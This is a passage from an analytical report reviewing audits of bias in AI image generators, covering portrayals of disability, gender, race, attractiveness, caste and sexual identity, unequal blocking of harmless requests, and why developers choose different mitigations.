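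Part of the conflict may come from the way the study measured mood. BLIP's answers show how many images are negative, while the raters compared how negative two images are. If 99.3% of SDXL's images and 88.0% of DALL·E 3's count as negative, both images in a random pair will be negative

0.993 × 0.880 ≈ 87%

of the time, and the software's labels can't rank them. Suppose nearly all of SDXL's pictures are mildly gloomy, while DALL·E 3 produces a few cheerful ones and many very bleak ones. The software would then find DALL·E 3 less negative, and raters would usually pick its image as the more negative one. Both results would be correct.

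The human result is fairly solid as a description of these pairs, but it comes from only three raters. One rater chose DALL·E 3's image as the more negative in 27 of 31 pairs, while the other two did so in 19 and 20. Without the first rater, the count is 39 of 62, which chance could plausibly produce (p ≈ 0.06). The majority verdict on each pair gives a better test, because three opinions about the same pair are not independent. By majority, DALL·E 3's image was the more negative in 24 of 31 pairs, which chance alone would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.003).

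Agreement among the three raters was only fair, with a kappa of 0.27 on a version of the measure for three or more people. All three agreed on 55% of the pairs. If each had chosen at random, picking DALL·E 3 71% of the time, all three would have agreed on about 38%.

### Whether the gap between disabilities widened

In their discussion, Tian and colleagues argue that DALL·E 3 portrayed physical and sensory disabilities more positively than SDXL did, and mental disorders more negatively, which widened the gap between them. Their own results don't support the claim that the gap widened. They also suggest that stronger mitigation can amplify stereotypes by adding exaggerated features.

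| Share of images rated negative | SDXL: mental, physical or sensory | SDXL: gap in points | DALL·E 3: mental, physical or sensory | DALL·E 3: gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mood | 99.3%, 34.3% | 65.0 | 88.0%, 62.7% | 25.3 |
| Atmosphere of the setting | 26.3%, 0% | 26.3 | 22.0%, 0.7% | 21.3 |
| Emotion in the face or body | 2.7%, 0% | 2.7 | 1.0%, 0% | 1.0 |

According to the software, the gap was smaller in DALL·E 3 on every question. The same paper's results section says DALL·E 3's mitigations appear to moderate the difference, which contradicts the discussion section.

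The gap in overall mood narrowed mainly because DALL·E 3 portrayed physical and sensory disabilities more negatively than SDXL did, so a developer who tracked only the gap would mistake the change for progress. Of the 39.7-point reduction, 28.4 points came from more negative images of blind people, deaf people and people with mobility impairments, and 11.3 came from less negative images of mental disorders. The share of physical and sensory disability images with a positive mood fell from 65.7% in SDXL to 36.7% in DALL·E 3, and the share showing a positive emotion fell from 61.3% to 26.0%.

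The raters also compared images of mental disorders with images of physical or sensory disabilities from the same system, and found the mental disorder image more negative in 46 of 48 judgments for SDXL and 41 of 48 for DALL·E 3. This again suggests a slightly smaller gap in DALL·E 3, but the difference between the systems could be due to chance (p = .161).

This test could not have detected a much wider gap, because SDXL was already close to the maximum of 48 and a choice between two images doesn't record how far apart they are. The raters never compared SDXL's images of physical and sensory disabilities with DALL·E 3's. Since people and software disagreed about mental disorders, people might also disagree with the software's finding that DALL·E 3 made these images gloomier.

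### The missing rewritten prompts

SDXL and DALL·E 3 differ in many ways besides their mitigations, so even a clear difference between their images would not show the effect of mitigation. DALL·E 3's rewriter further complicates the comparison because it served partly to improve image quality. According to OpenAI's *What’s new with DALL·E-3?*, very detailed prompts gave much better images. SDXL received "photo of a person with a disability" 100 times, while DALL·E 3's image model probably received many different descriptions, because the study requested DALL·E 3's images one at a time and the rewriter processed each request.

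The prompt rewriter alone could explain why DALL·E 3's images varied more, and it could also explain the dark rooms. If it expanded "a person with depression" into a figure sitting alone by a rainy window, the bleakness would come from a step meant to add detail and might have nothing to do with OpenAI's efforts to diversify the people in its images.

Researchers could have settled much of this with the rewritten prompts, which the API returned with the images, by checking how often the words "wheelchair" or "alone" appeared and running the same descriptions through SDXL. Tian and colleagues' appendix lists the model name, prompt, image size and other settings, but none of the rewritten prompts. According to its *DALL·E 3* page, OpenAI has since shut down the model and removed it from the API, so nobody can collect new rewrites there. The cause will probably remain unknown unless someone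 saved the original responses.

Unlike the SDXL study, *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) compares outputs from the same trained model. It used the single word "Depression" to prompt OpenAI's video model Sora 2 through both the Sora app and the API. The app mostly produced stories of recovery, while the API mostly produced static scenes with no resolution. The product around the model must therefore have made much of the difference.

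The app's community guidelines prohibit content that people might see as promoting depression. This could explain the hopeful endings, but the study does not identify which component produced them. The app's version is also not clearly better, because someone with long-term depression might find a recovery story just as inaccurate as a static scene, even though it is more positive.

Blocking can also determine how mental illness appears. *Biased AI generated images of mental illness* tested the same prompts on several systems. DALL·E 3 blocked requests for a person with a severe mental illness under its content policy. Microsoft's Designer refused to produce a realistic image of a psychiatric ward, while Midjourney refused none of the prompts. The paper describes the images that DALL·E 3 did produce as quite neutral, with no difference in kind between psychiatric and other medical subjects.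 This finding conflicts with the bleak pictures in the SDXL comparison, although the prompts were different and OpenAI may have changed the system between the two studies.

The same investigators asked for a realistic image of a session of electroconvulsive therapy, a hospital treatment for severe depression. One result was a cartoon of a woman in an electrode cap surrounded by butterflies and flowers. A sentiment classifier would probably rate the image as positive, but the investigators thought it trivialised the treatment and fitted the prejudice that people with severe mental illness are like children.

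### What disabled people notice

*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups in which 25 disabled people discussed generated images. Participants repeatedly saw the same reductive types of person for each disability, and recognised many as stereotypes from wider society. Later summaries of the study describe images of people who looked sad, lonely, inactive or incapable, and some images in the style of superhero or horror films.

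The participants also described pictures as dehumanising when they showed the device more prominently than the person using it. A program that checks for a wheelchair would give such a picture the top score. CLIP might even score it higher than a portrait in which the wheelchair is partly out of view, because the prompt mentions a disability and the wheelchair is the clearest sign of one.

*Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) covers newer systems. The researchers worked for three months with the project leads of three organisations: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya and one for people with dwarfism in the US. Each lead consulted members, collected photographs that represented the community well, and explained the choices. The researchers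 turned 100 of these explanations per community into prompts for GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 Ultra and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Each lead then rated about 300 of the generated images from 1 to 5.

One image showed a teacher of short stature on a step stool at a blackboard. The Kenyan lead liked the blackboard but said the teacher looked like a child in a school uniform. She also said the stool was unsafe because a person could easily fall off it, and that she and others use a folding kind with an extra step. An object detector would have found a person, a blackboard and a stool, and marked everything in the prompt as present.

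Some images for the two short-stature communities wrongly showed people of average height. Members of the organisation for people with vision impairments wanted realistic eyes, without distortion or enlargement, and their lead wanted hands placed on a Braille device the way a reader holds them. Thieme and colleagues cite earlier work in which common automatic scores were lower for authentic pictures of assistive devices than for inaccurate ones, such as a Braille display drawn as a sheet of paper. A developer who tuned a model to those scores could make its pictures of assistive devices less accurate.

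The ratings probably make the three systems look better than they are, because the researchers removed clearly offensive images before the leads saw any. Only one lead rated the images for each community, and the published findings describe the reasons for the ratings without comparing the three systems. The study is therefore good evidence of what a knowledgeable viewer notices, but not of which developer does best.

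Disabled people do not share a single view of how they should be portrayed that a developer could adopt. At a workshop in Nairobi, some people with vision impairments worried that rural scenes would reinforce stereotypes, but they also feared leaving rural members out. Their lead later met many farmers with vision impairments and added farming to the library. The American lead wanted some pictures to show strangers staring at people with dwarfism, because that still happens. A filter or rewriter that made every scene cheerful would remove the staring, which she considers true to life.

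In *Comparing Images of Depression in Mass Media and AI-Generated Pictures*, respondents, including people with depression, thought both the media and AI-generated images reproduced stigma. They judged the AI-generated images more stereotyped and more likely to show people as marginalised or excluded, and the media images more realistic and appropriate. This suggests that photo editors can illustrate depression with less stigma, and that the subject alone does not explain the stereotypes in the AI images.

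### Whether users can correct the portrayal

*Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations* (2025) tested whether users could fix some of these faults by editing their prompts. The 21 participants, who had disabilities, health conditions or accessibility needs, wrote and edited prompts about subjects they chose, much as they would in everyday use. Editing the prompts largely failed to improve the portrayal. Participants also described harm from having to look at the results, so leaving corrections to users exposes them to harm that developers avoid.

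The benchmark by Lichtenberg and colleagues gives a slightly more hopeful result for one kind of edit, adding an activity such as reading or walking. They used CLIP to score how warm and how competent people looked. Images of disabled people with no context scored low on both, and adding an activity raised the competence score most. But CLIP may associate wheelchairs with incompetence, so the score could rise because the wheelchair takes up less of the picture. No disabled people checked the scores, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

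Many people who request images of disability are not disabled and may not recognise stereotypes in them. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of helping them, with DALL·E 3 images and 103 participants, 35 of whom were disabled. One was a page explaining four kinds of stereotype: pity, superhuman or extreme imagery, medical or deathly scenes, and assistive devices that are wrong or overshadow the person. The other was a language model's feedback on each image. Each participant rated ten images, received one form of help, both or neither, and then rated the same images again.

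The explanatory page made people less willing to use stereotyped images in a presentation. Their average willingness rating fell by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, for example from 3.8 to 3.2. The language model's feedback had no detectable effect. Some participants followed the feedback even when it was wrong, so replacing human review with an automatic check could introduce new errors.

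Neither form of help significantly changed how well participants thought the images represented disabled people. Many wanted the person to "look" disabled, and some accepted a stereotype to get that. Disabled participants also differed in how much they changed their ratings after receiving help. Two of them lowered their ratings of a picture of a blind person in a blindfold from 7 to 1. Another lowered their rating of a picture of a sad-looking person with epilepsy only from 6 to 5, despite writing that it suggested a life defined by suffering.

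Mack and colleagues also watched ten people generate 119 images of their own with both forms of help. Some participants recognised a stereotype but struggled to write a prompt that removed it. This matches the experience of the 21 people who wrote their own prompts. It also limits what education can achieve, because a user who has learned to reject images of blind people in blindfolds still needs a system that can draw a blind person without one.

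## Audits of gender, race and other identities across deployed systems

An audit that sends the same prompts to several hosted products compares their prompt rewriters and filters as well as their models. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, largely avoided this by running six open-weight models on their own computers. They asked for portraits of five hospital professions, using either the plain word "portrait" or adding "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral". They generated 100 images for each combination of model, profession and wording, and labelled all 15,000 by eye as male or female.

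| Share of women, averaged over the five wordings | Cardiologist | Hospital director | Paramedic | Surgeon | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 27% | 83% | 91% | 77% | 100% |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 4% | 57% | 7% | 0% | 100% |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 7% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen-Image | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8% | 15% | 33% | 8% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 7% | 18% | 37% | 3% | 100% |

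All 3,000 nurses in the generated images were women. In five of the six models, at most 8% of surgeons were women, compared with the 17% that Vandewiele and colleagues cite for the UK. FLUX.1-dev showed mostly women in every profession except cardiology.

Prompt wording strongly affected the gender balance in some models and barely affected it in others. Women made up 95% of FLUX.1-dev's surgeons in "beautiful" portraits and 33% in "corporate" ones, while Qwen-Image's surgeons were always men. Vandewiele and colleagues conclude that "corporate" favors men, but their counts support this mainly for FLUX.1-dev. In HiDream, the share of women among hospital directors rose from 28% with the plain wording to 75% with "corporate".

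No hosted service's rewriter or filter was involved, so neither can explain these differences. Training data, post-training, text encoders and guidance settings, which ranged from 1 to 8, could all have contributed. Qwen-Image may also still read requests through its default system prompt when run locally.

### Opposite defaults in Gemini and GPT Image

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, nicknamed Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 through their APIs in January 2026. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each model made 400 images per prompt, and face-analysis software labelled all 3,200.

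| | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Women, all prompts | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Women, "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| Women, "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| Women, "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| Women, "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Average apparent age | 26.5 | 31.7 |

Balestri suggests that Google may have over-corrected for a male bias in its training data, while OpenAI's model stayed closer to its data. The race results make over-correction less likely, because a general attempt to diversify people would probably have changed race as well. The software labelled none of the 1,600 people in Gemini's images as Black. In tests by Onoda and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev also showed 91% women for prompts about "a person", so a model can default strongly to women without any known measure to promote them.

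The label "White" covered a wide range of skin tones. For the prompt "a person", about 71% of Gemini's faces were in the third-lightest category or darker on the six-step Fitzpatrick skin scale, compared with about 6% of GPT Image 1.5's. Balestri corrected for lighting but could not separate skin color from makeup, which was more visible on the women, so blush could account for some of the apparent difference in skin tone.

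These results look much worse for OpenAI than its own March 2025 figures, in which 67% of the people in GPT-4o's single-person images were white, but the two tests used different models, prompts, interfaces and labelling methods. OpenAI's prompts included occupations, and GPT-4o's image generator received requests through a chat model, which may have added variety. Running Balestri's four prompts on the same image model with and without a chat model would test whether the chat model adds variety.

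### Why audits of the same system disagree

OpenAI reported that women made up 14% of the people DALL·E 3 showed alone, while women averaged 64% in the DALL·E 3 images that Raza and colleagues collected for five occupations. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, which audited images of critical-care doctors, found an even higher share of women.

| Share of women | Adult critical care | Paediatric critical care |
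|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 78.3% | 77.3% |
| Midjourney 6.0 | 9.3% | 20.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 19.7% | 60.3% |
| Actual attending (senior) physicians | 27.3% | 49.6% |

Midjourney and Stable Diffusion both showed more women in the specialty where more women work. DALL·E 3 showed almost the same share of women in both specialties, as it might if a prompt rewriter added women without considering the specialty. But a rewriter that aimed for balance should have produced about 50% women, and OpenAI's test of DALL·E 3 also suggests otherwise. Checking the rewritten prompts would show whether three quarters of them included the word "woman".

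Audits can also produce conflicting results for a model whose weights never change. FLUX.1-dev generated 65% men across the occupations that Onoda and colleagues tested, but mostly women in the hospital study. Raza and colleagues found no women in its images of software engineers, but 56% women in its images of chief executives. Whether FLUX.1-dev appears to favor men or women can therefore depend on the choice of occupations and wording.

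Gemini shows a similar contrast, as its strong female default for "a person" evidently doesn't extend to every profession. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* covers 4,400 images of anaesthesia, pain and intensive-care staff from DALL·E 3, Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Gemini, which two anaesthesiologists labelled. Men predominated across the roles and models, with an average share of 68.5% and up to 90% in leadership positions.

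Small samples cause some of the other conflicts. *Generative AI in Medicine* used 100 images per specialty and found that the share of women differed significantly from the share among US trainee doctors in 12 of 19 specialties. It contrasts this with an earlier study that found no significant difference using 12 images per specialty. If half of the real doctors in a specialty were women and a model showed 25%, a test would detect the difference about 39% of the time with 12 images and almost always with 100. However, the two studies may not conflict, because the earlier result concerned ethnicity and the newer one gender.

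Whether a group counts as underrepresented also depends on what the images are compared with. *Seeing Is Believing?* compares images of doctors in 30 specialties with staff of the National Health Service in England, 53% of whom were women. Women made up 14% of the doctors in images from DeepAI and 21% in images from Microsoft Designer, far below both the NHS figure and an equal share. But *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists* reports 69% men in generated images and 73% in the US profession, so the images show too few men compared with the profession but too many compared with an equal share.

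*Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) tested DALL·E 3, Meta's Emu, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade on a range of professions and found that none was clearly closest to an even gender split. This is no evidence that DALL·E 3's extra mitigations made its gender balance better than that of the open-weight models.

### When a request contradicts the stereotype

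Users can avoid a default by naming the trait they want, but only if the model follows the request. AlgorithmWatch's small comparison of Midjourney, Kandinsky and Adobe Firefly included a prompt for a doctor from Ghana talking with a child in an Oslo cancer ward. AlgorithmWatch found no dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child in 16 pictures from each system, even though Firefly varied people more than the others did when prompts didn't specify their traits.

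Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, tested such requests on a much larger scale. They turned written stereotypes into scenes and wrote three prompts for each: one left a trait open, one named the stereotypical trait and one named its opposite. They kept the 1,831 of 4,705 scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype. They then used a model that can interpret images to judge the results.

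Qwen-Image followed 72% of the requests that matched a stereotype and 48% of those that contradicted one. In scenes where all three of its default images had shown the stereotype, it followed 97% and 54% of these requests, respectively, and 31% of the images for requests that contradicted the stereotype still showed it. When Dai and colleagues asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", every image they sampled showed a man. Stable Diffusion 3 was even less responsive, following 38% of the requests that contradicted the stereotype in scenes where its own default was strongest. A prompt rewriter therefore can't always override a strong default by adding a word.

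Dai and colleagues also compared how four models depicted the open prompts. The stereotype score runs from 0 to 5.

| Model | Requests that returned an image | Average stereotype score | Images that matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 100% | 3.22 | 77.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 100% | 3.39 | 87.5% |
| GPT Image 2 | 99.7% | 3.49 | 99.6% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Image) | 78.8% | 3.16 | 98.2% |

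The scores don't measure how often these models stereotype people in general, because Dai and colleagues chose scenes where Qwen-Image had failed. Nano Banana 2's apparent lead is also unreliable because more than a fifth of its images are missing. Its average would be about 2.5 if all the missing images had scored 0 and about 3.6 if they had all scored 5, a range that includes the other three scores.

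The ranking doesn't follow the developers' known mitigations either. OpenAI documents several layers of checks, yet GPT Image 2 had the highest stereotype score.

Twelve student volunteers from the research group rated 100 of the scenes, and their scores correlated fairly well with the software's (0.76). Dai and colleagues do not report whether the raters belonged to the groups shown. The raters and the software sometimes disagreed completely. For a picture of someone driving a golf cart to help a resort guest, the raters' average score for racial stereotyping was 4.25 and the software's was 0. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) collected user ratings of images from five models, including Midjourney 6.1, DALL·E 3 and FLUX.1-dev, and also found that standard metrics only partly matched people's judgments.

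### Attractiveness, age and body type

The largest of these audits, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), examined the faces that 27 systems produce when a prompt doesn't mention beauty. It combined 14 racial, ethnic and national terms with two sexes and eight occupations, and collected 51,300 faces. Three programs scored the faces for attractiveness, and 550 US adults rated a sample of 1,374 generated and photographed faces on a scale of 1 to 7.

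The table shows the difference in score between faces from prompts for white people and those from prompts for Black or Nigerian people. The scores come from SCUT, a program trained on ratings by people in China, which scores faces on a five-point scale. The last column gives the human raters' average for each system's faces. Photographs averaged 3.10.

| System | White minus Black | White minus Nigerian | Human rating |
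|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 5.16 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 4.91 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.52 | 0.66 | 3.47 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 3.71 |
| Midjourney 7 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 4.67 |
| Midjourney 8 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 4.72 |
| Grok Image | 0.75 | 0.79 | 3.68 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.57 | 0.72 | 4.62 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.50 | 0.55 | 5.03 |
| FLUX.2 | 1.09 | 1.33 | – |
| Qwen-Image | 0.91 | 0.97 | 4.48 |

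Both programs made specifically to rate attractiveness scored White faces higher than Black and Nigerian faces in all 27 systems. All three programs used ranked Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three places, though they did not all rank the same group highest.

Such programs may be biased toward white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also ran them on photographs of real people. SCUT's gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated images. A constant bias in the program can't explain this difference, although the program might respond more strongly to studio lighting or smooth skin on white faces.

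Nationality had its own effect on scores. Nigerian faces scored below Black faces in general, Mexican faces below Hispanic or Latino faces, and Indian faces below South Asian faces. An audit that used only broad racial categories would have missed these differences.

The attractiveness results don't match what developers disclose. OpenAI and Google both describe filters and safety checks, yet human raters found GPT Image 1.5's faces the most attractive and Nano Banana Pro's about as attractive as those in ordinary photographs. The attractiveness gap between white and Nigerian faces widened from GPT Image 1.5 to GPT Image 2 and more than doubled from FLUX.1-dev to FLUX.2. Reward models that score attractive faces higher could contribute, but Alvero and colleagues can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of changes in data, filters and architecture.

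From Midjourney 6 to Midjourney 8, the attractiveness gap between generated faces and photographs narrowed in the programs' scores but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points in the human ratings. A developer that tracked only the programs' scores would conclude that it had reduced the bias, even though human raters saw it increase.

Alvero and colleagues tested whether seeing very attractive generated faces affects how people judge real job candidates, in a hiring experiment with 570 US adults. Participants who had first seen job applications with these faces chose 72.5% of a set of real candidates for interview, while those who had first seen ordinary photographs chose 77.4% of the same candidates. The researchers picked eight faces with an average attractiveness rating of 5.75, so typical output might have a smaller effect.

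Most audits measure age and body type less carefully. In the audit of anaesthesia, pain and intensive-care staff, people over 60 made up less than 3% of the images and appeared mainly in leadership roles. Kayser-Bril used the names of German candidates to generate 8,700 images with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6 and Stable Diffusion XL, and describes the women as consistently young, white and thin, and the men as often in their fifties, with large chins and beards. DALL·E 3's images seemed the most stereotyped, even though its rewriter added varied ancestries to prompts.

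This is an impression from browsing the images. Kayser-Bril did not count ages or body types because automatic labelling would have added errors.

### Nationality, religion and caste

A name can change a portrait even when the prompt mentions no nationality or religion. In the candidate test, the names produced images with Turkish, Armenian and Thai flags and some women wearing headscarves. Some names also produced images of angry people who seemed close to violence, which Kayser-Bril interprets as possible anti-Muslim bias.

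Different parts of a system can cause the same stereotype. In the published examples, DALL·E 3's rewriter removed the candidate's name. If it did so every time, any headscarf in DALL·E 3's pictures must have come from the rewriter's description or the image model's response to it. Stable Diffusion XL may have received the name directly. Removing a name for privacy can shift the inference about a person's religion from the image model to the rewriter.

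Several candidates who saw their own results were relieved that the pictures did not look like them, since realistic fakes could have misled voters. Alexandra Geese, whom one of the systems had depicted as a goose, felt lucky to have a confusing name. Carola Rackete thought systems should not depict anyone without consent, however realistic the result. The candidates' relief was more about the risk of impersonation than the fairness of the portrayal, so it is little evidence of whether the headscarves or angry faces were acceptable.

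Viewers may need background knowledge to recognise some stereotypes, such as those about caste. Caste is a hereditary ranking in South Asian societies, with Brahmins at the top and Dalits, whom higher castes treated as "untouchable", at the bottom. Ghosh (2024), in *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, made 100 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion and compared them with the model's default depiction of an "Indian person". The default most resembled high-caste people. Dalits appeared poor, in rural areas and at protests.

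Ghosh's prompts named the castes, whereas Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Categories of Caste*, used 16 personal names in their prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Some names had surnames that suggest a caste, and others had ambiguous surnames or none. The prompts placed one or two of these people in everyday scenes, such as eating, studying, working or praying. The team generated 1,536 images in December 2025 and interpreted them partly by drawing on their own experience of growing up in different regions of India.

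In the generated images, one person with an upper-caste name stood on a clean street with flowers, while one with a lower-caste name stood on a dirty street in worn clothes, holding a broom. When a Brahmin and someone from a lower caste prayed together, the Brahmin led. One workplace scene included a banner with the name of a lower-caste community, which labelled the neighbourhood by caste. Hindu gods appeared in homes, schools and workplaces, although the prompts did not mention religion and some of the names were Muslim or Christian.

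A count of faces or skin tones would have missed nearly all of this. But Singh and colleagues don't report how often each pattern occurred, and they made only one image per prompt for each name or pair. They also chose the names, wrote the prompts and interpreted the images knowing which name had produced each person. Raters from several castes could judge the same images without seeing the names, which would show how visible the patterns are to other people.

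Some prompts included a list of localities or kinds of work for Gemini to choose from. This makes the assignments easier to compare, but Gemini might not have introduced all of those places and jobs without the list. Google has disclosed data filtering and post-training for its recent image models without mentioning caste, so the result can't be linked to a known mitigation.

### Gender identity and sexuality

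Most of the newer audits can't measure how systems portray transgender and non-binary people. Balestri's software offered only two genders, and Alvero and colleagues used only "female" and "male" in their prompts. Vandewiele and colleagues reported no androgynous figures in 15,000 images. Their finding describes the models' defaults, but not how the models respond when someone asks for a non-binary surgeon.

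*Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) compared images of cisgender people, whose gender matches the one assigned at birth, with images of trans, non-binary, queer and two-spirit people from three systems. Two-spirit is a term for certain gender identities in Indigenous North American cultures. The study measured how photographic the images looked and how often they contained nudity, symbols or flags. Its title refers to the concern that systems misrepresent these groups through stereotypes and sexual content.

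The study also surveyed people who were not cisgender about possible harms and asked how satisfied they were with various remedies. The respondents were English speakers with some knowledge of AI, recruited through social media and the group Queer in AI. Their judgments are more relevant than a classifier's, but the systems they discussed are several generations old, so the results can't show how GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana 2 portrays trans people.

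Sexual orientation is harder to audit because a portrait may show no sign of it. When Dai and colleagues requested both sides of a stereotype about sexual orientation, both requests succeeded in at most 8% of cases. Their judges could identify neither orientation in more than 90% of the images from open prompts, so a low stereotype rate may only mean that the judges could not tell people's orientation. A higher recognition rate would not necessarily be an improvement, because a model could achieve it by adding rainbow flags or making people more sexualised, as in the case of the artist who wanted a picture of a gay man.

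### Are harmless requests blocked unequally?

Smith and colleagues call the selective suppression of some identities censorship bias. Current evidence on how often it happens is thin.

IMPLICIT-Bench reports the largest recent figures for prompts that produced no image. Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 44.0% of open prompts about racial stereotypes, 29.9% of those about religion and 19.0% about professions. GPT Image 2 failed on only 18 of 5,493 requests, or 0.3%.

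The figures don't prove that naming an identity caused the refusals, because Dai and colleagues did not run the same sentences without the identity terms. Many of the prompts were abstract and hard to illustrate, such as "Brahmin people in a general social perception". Nano Banana 2 also refused a prompt that named no race or religion, about a bartender "being described" after taking an order. In Google's app it sometimes answered such prompts with text, so it may have processed them as requests for writing.

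*Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested photo editing and found the opposite difference between the companies. It repeated the same editing request on the same picture five times, and Gemini refused much less often than GPT and was more consistent across attempts. Refusals varied between identity groups, but also between photo collections, so something other than identity must have influenced them. Editing a photograph raises different safety concerns from generating an image of an invented person, and a company could reasonably be stricter about one than the other.

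Earlier evidence suggests that some filters flag prompts for mentioning stigmatised traits. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested 161 prompts on several models. At least one model moderated requests for realistic portraits of people with obesity, severe acne or mental health issues. None moderated the requests for an aggressive person, a person with a criminal record or a person with a gender non-conforming appearance. These results count a prompt as moderated even if a single model blocked it once, so they don't show which groups systems block most often.

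Kayser-Bril instead found a difference by language. In a test with German and English prompts, only 40 of the 8,700 images failed to appear, almost all of them for German prompts. Balestri cites earlier work in which ChatGPT's GPT-4o moderated sexual and female-specific content more strictly than violent or male-specific content. Neither result shows how current filters treat a harmless request that names a minority.

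Benchmarks of excessive refusal don't necessarily answer the question either. *OVERT* (2025) pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones. Both prompts in one pair place a gay astronaut in danger in space, and the harmful one adds a heterosexual astronaut who watches unharmed. The pair tests whether a system can distinguish a hateful scene from a harmless one, but because both prompts include the word "homosexual", it can't show whether that word makes a refusal more likely.

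A direct test would change only the identity in an ordinary request, for example "a woman reading in a park" and "a transgender woman reading in a park". It would repeat each request and record whether the chat model, the input check or the output check stopped it. Detecting a rise in refusals from 5% to 10% would take about 430 independent requests for each version, using the same calculation as for a difference in shares. The test could use many everyday scenes so that one unusual prompt doesn't skew the result.

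## Why developers choose different interventions

Developers have published few reasons for choosing one mitigation over another. The table grades the likely reasons. "Documented" means a developer has given the reason, "supported" means outside tests or interviews point to it, and "conjecture" means it is plausible but lacks direct evidence.

| Possible reason | Grade |
|---|---|
| Control over what reaches the user | Supported |
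| Cost and speed | Documented for DALL·E 3, conjecture for other systems |
| Training data and licences | Documented for Adobe's work on its data, but outside tests count against it as the cause of over-correction |
| Intended customers | Documented for Adobe and Google, conjecture for others |
| View of a good default | Documented for OpenAI, Google and Adobe, conjecture for others |
| Law and political pressure | Supported for AI developers in general, conjecture for any particular image model |

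### Control, speed and training data

A hosted service can enforce prompt rewriting or output checks, but a developer that publishes weights can't. Pruna AI hosts models but leaves the rewriting to its customers. Its *Addressing bias in models* suggests putting randomly chosen ethnicities, ages, professions and locations into prompts. One line of the sample code sets the probabilities at 20% each for African, Asian and Hispanic people, 15% each for Middle Eastern and European people, and 10% for Indigenous people. Anyone who copies the code uses those proportions by default, whatever country the pictures are for.

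A developer's control over its model only partly explains which interventions it chooses. A developer can fine-tune a model to depict a more even mix of people before publishing the weights, and it can test for bias whether or not it publishes them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored the reports that developers released with 186 AI models of many kinds, from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (a detailed evaluation). Stability AI averaged 0 for bias, while Meta, which had also released model weights, averaged 1.5. Midjourney runs a hosted service and could rewrite users' prompts, but AlgorithmWatch contrasted its stereotyped images with the "serious efforts" of other companies.

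Speed mattered in at least one case, since OpenAI cited latency when it launched DALL·E 3 without a second rewriter. OpenAI still promotes speed, and its launch post for ChatGPT Images 2.5 quotes a customer who praises the speed and cost of one version. But that doesn't show that OpenAI gave up a bias mitigation to make that version faster. The delay from an extra rewriting step should also matter less in a mode that already takes time to reason and search the web.

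Adobe Firefly's results weaken the case that training data cause over-correction. Adobe trained Firefly on stock images, openly licensed content and public-domain material so that customers could use the results without copyright concerns. If scraped web data had caused Gemini's false historical pictures, Firefly should have avoided similar errors. For *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, Albergotti (2024) gave Firefly prompts similar to those used with Gemini and got Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787, and Black Vikings. When asked to draw an old white man as a comic-book character, Firefly produced one, along with a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman.

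The two systems made similar errors despite being trained on very different data, which suggests that the errors came from something both companies had added to diversify the people in their images. The similarity also counts against analyst Ben Thompson's view, cited by Albergotti, that Gemini's faults came from a left-wing culture at Google, because Adobe had no comparable history of employee activism. However, the test used only a few prompts, and two companies with different cultures could still hold similar views about representation.

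Licensing affects which fixes a developer can use. Adobe runs its own stock library, and Adobe Design's *Building with everyone is just building better* describes how the company asks photographers to cast people from the communities they portray and updates image keywords to use respectful, accurate labels. A developer that scrapes the web has no such relationship with the photographers. In *Harm and Bias Evaluation and Solution for Adobe Firefly*, Li (2024), who managed Firefly's evaluation team, lists acquiring data to close gaps and "increasing variety during prompt inference" among Adobe's methods. The second method supports AlgorithmWatch's guess that Firefly alters prompts.

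### Who the product is for

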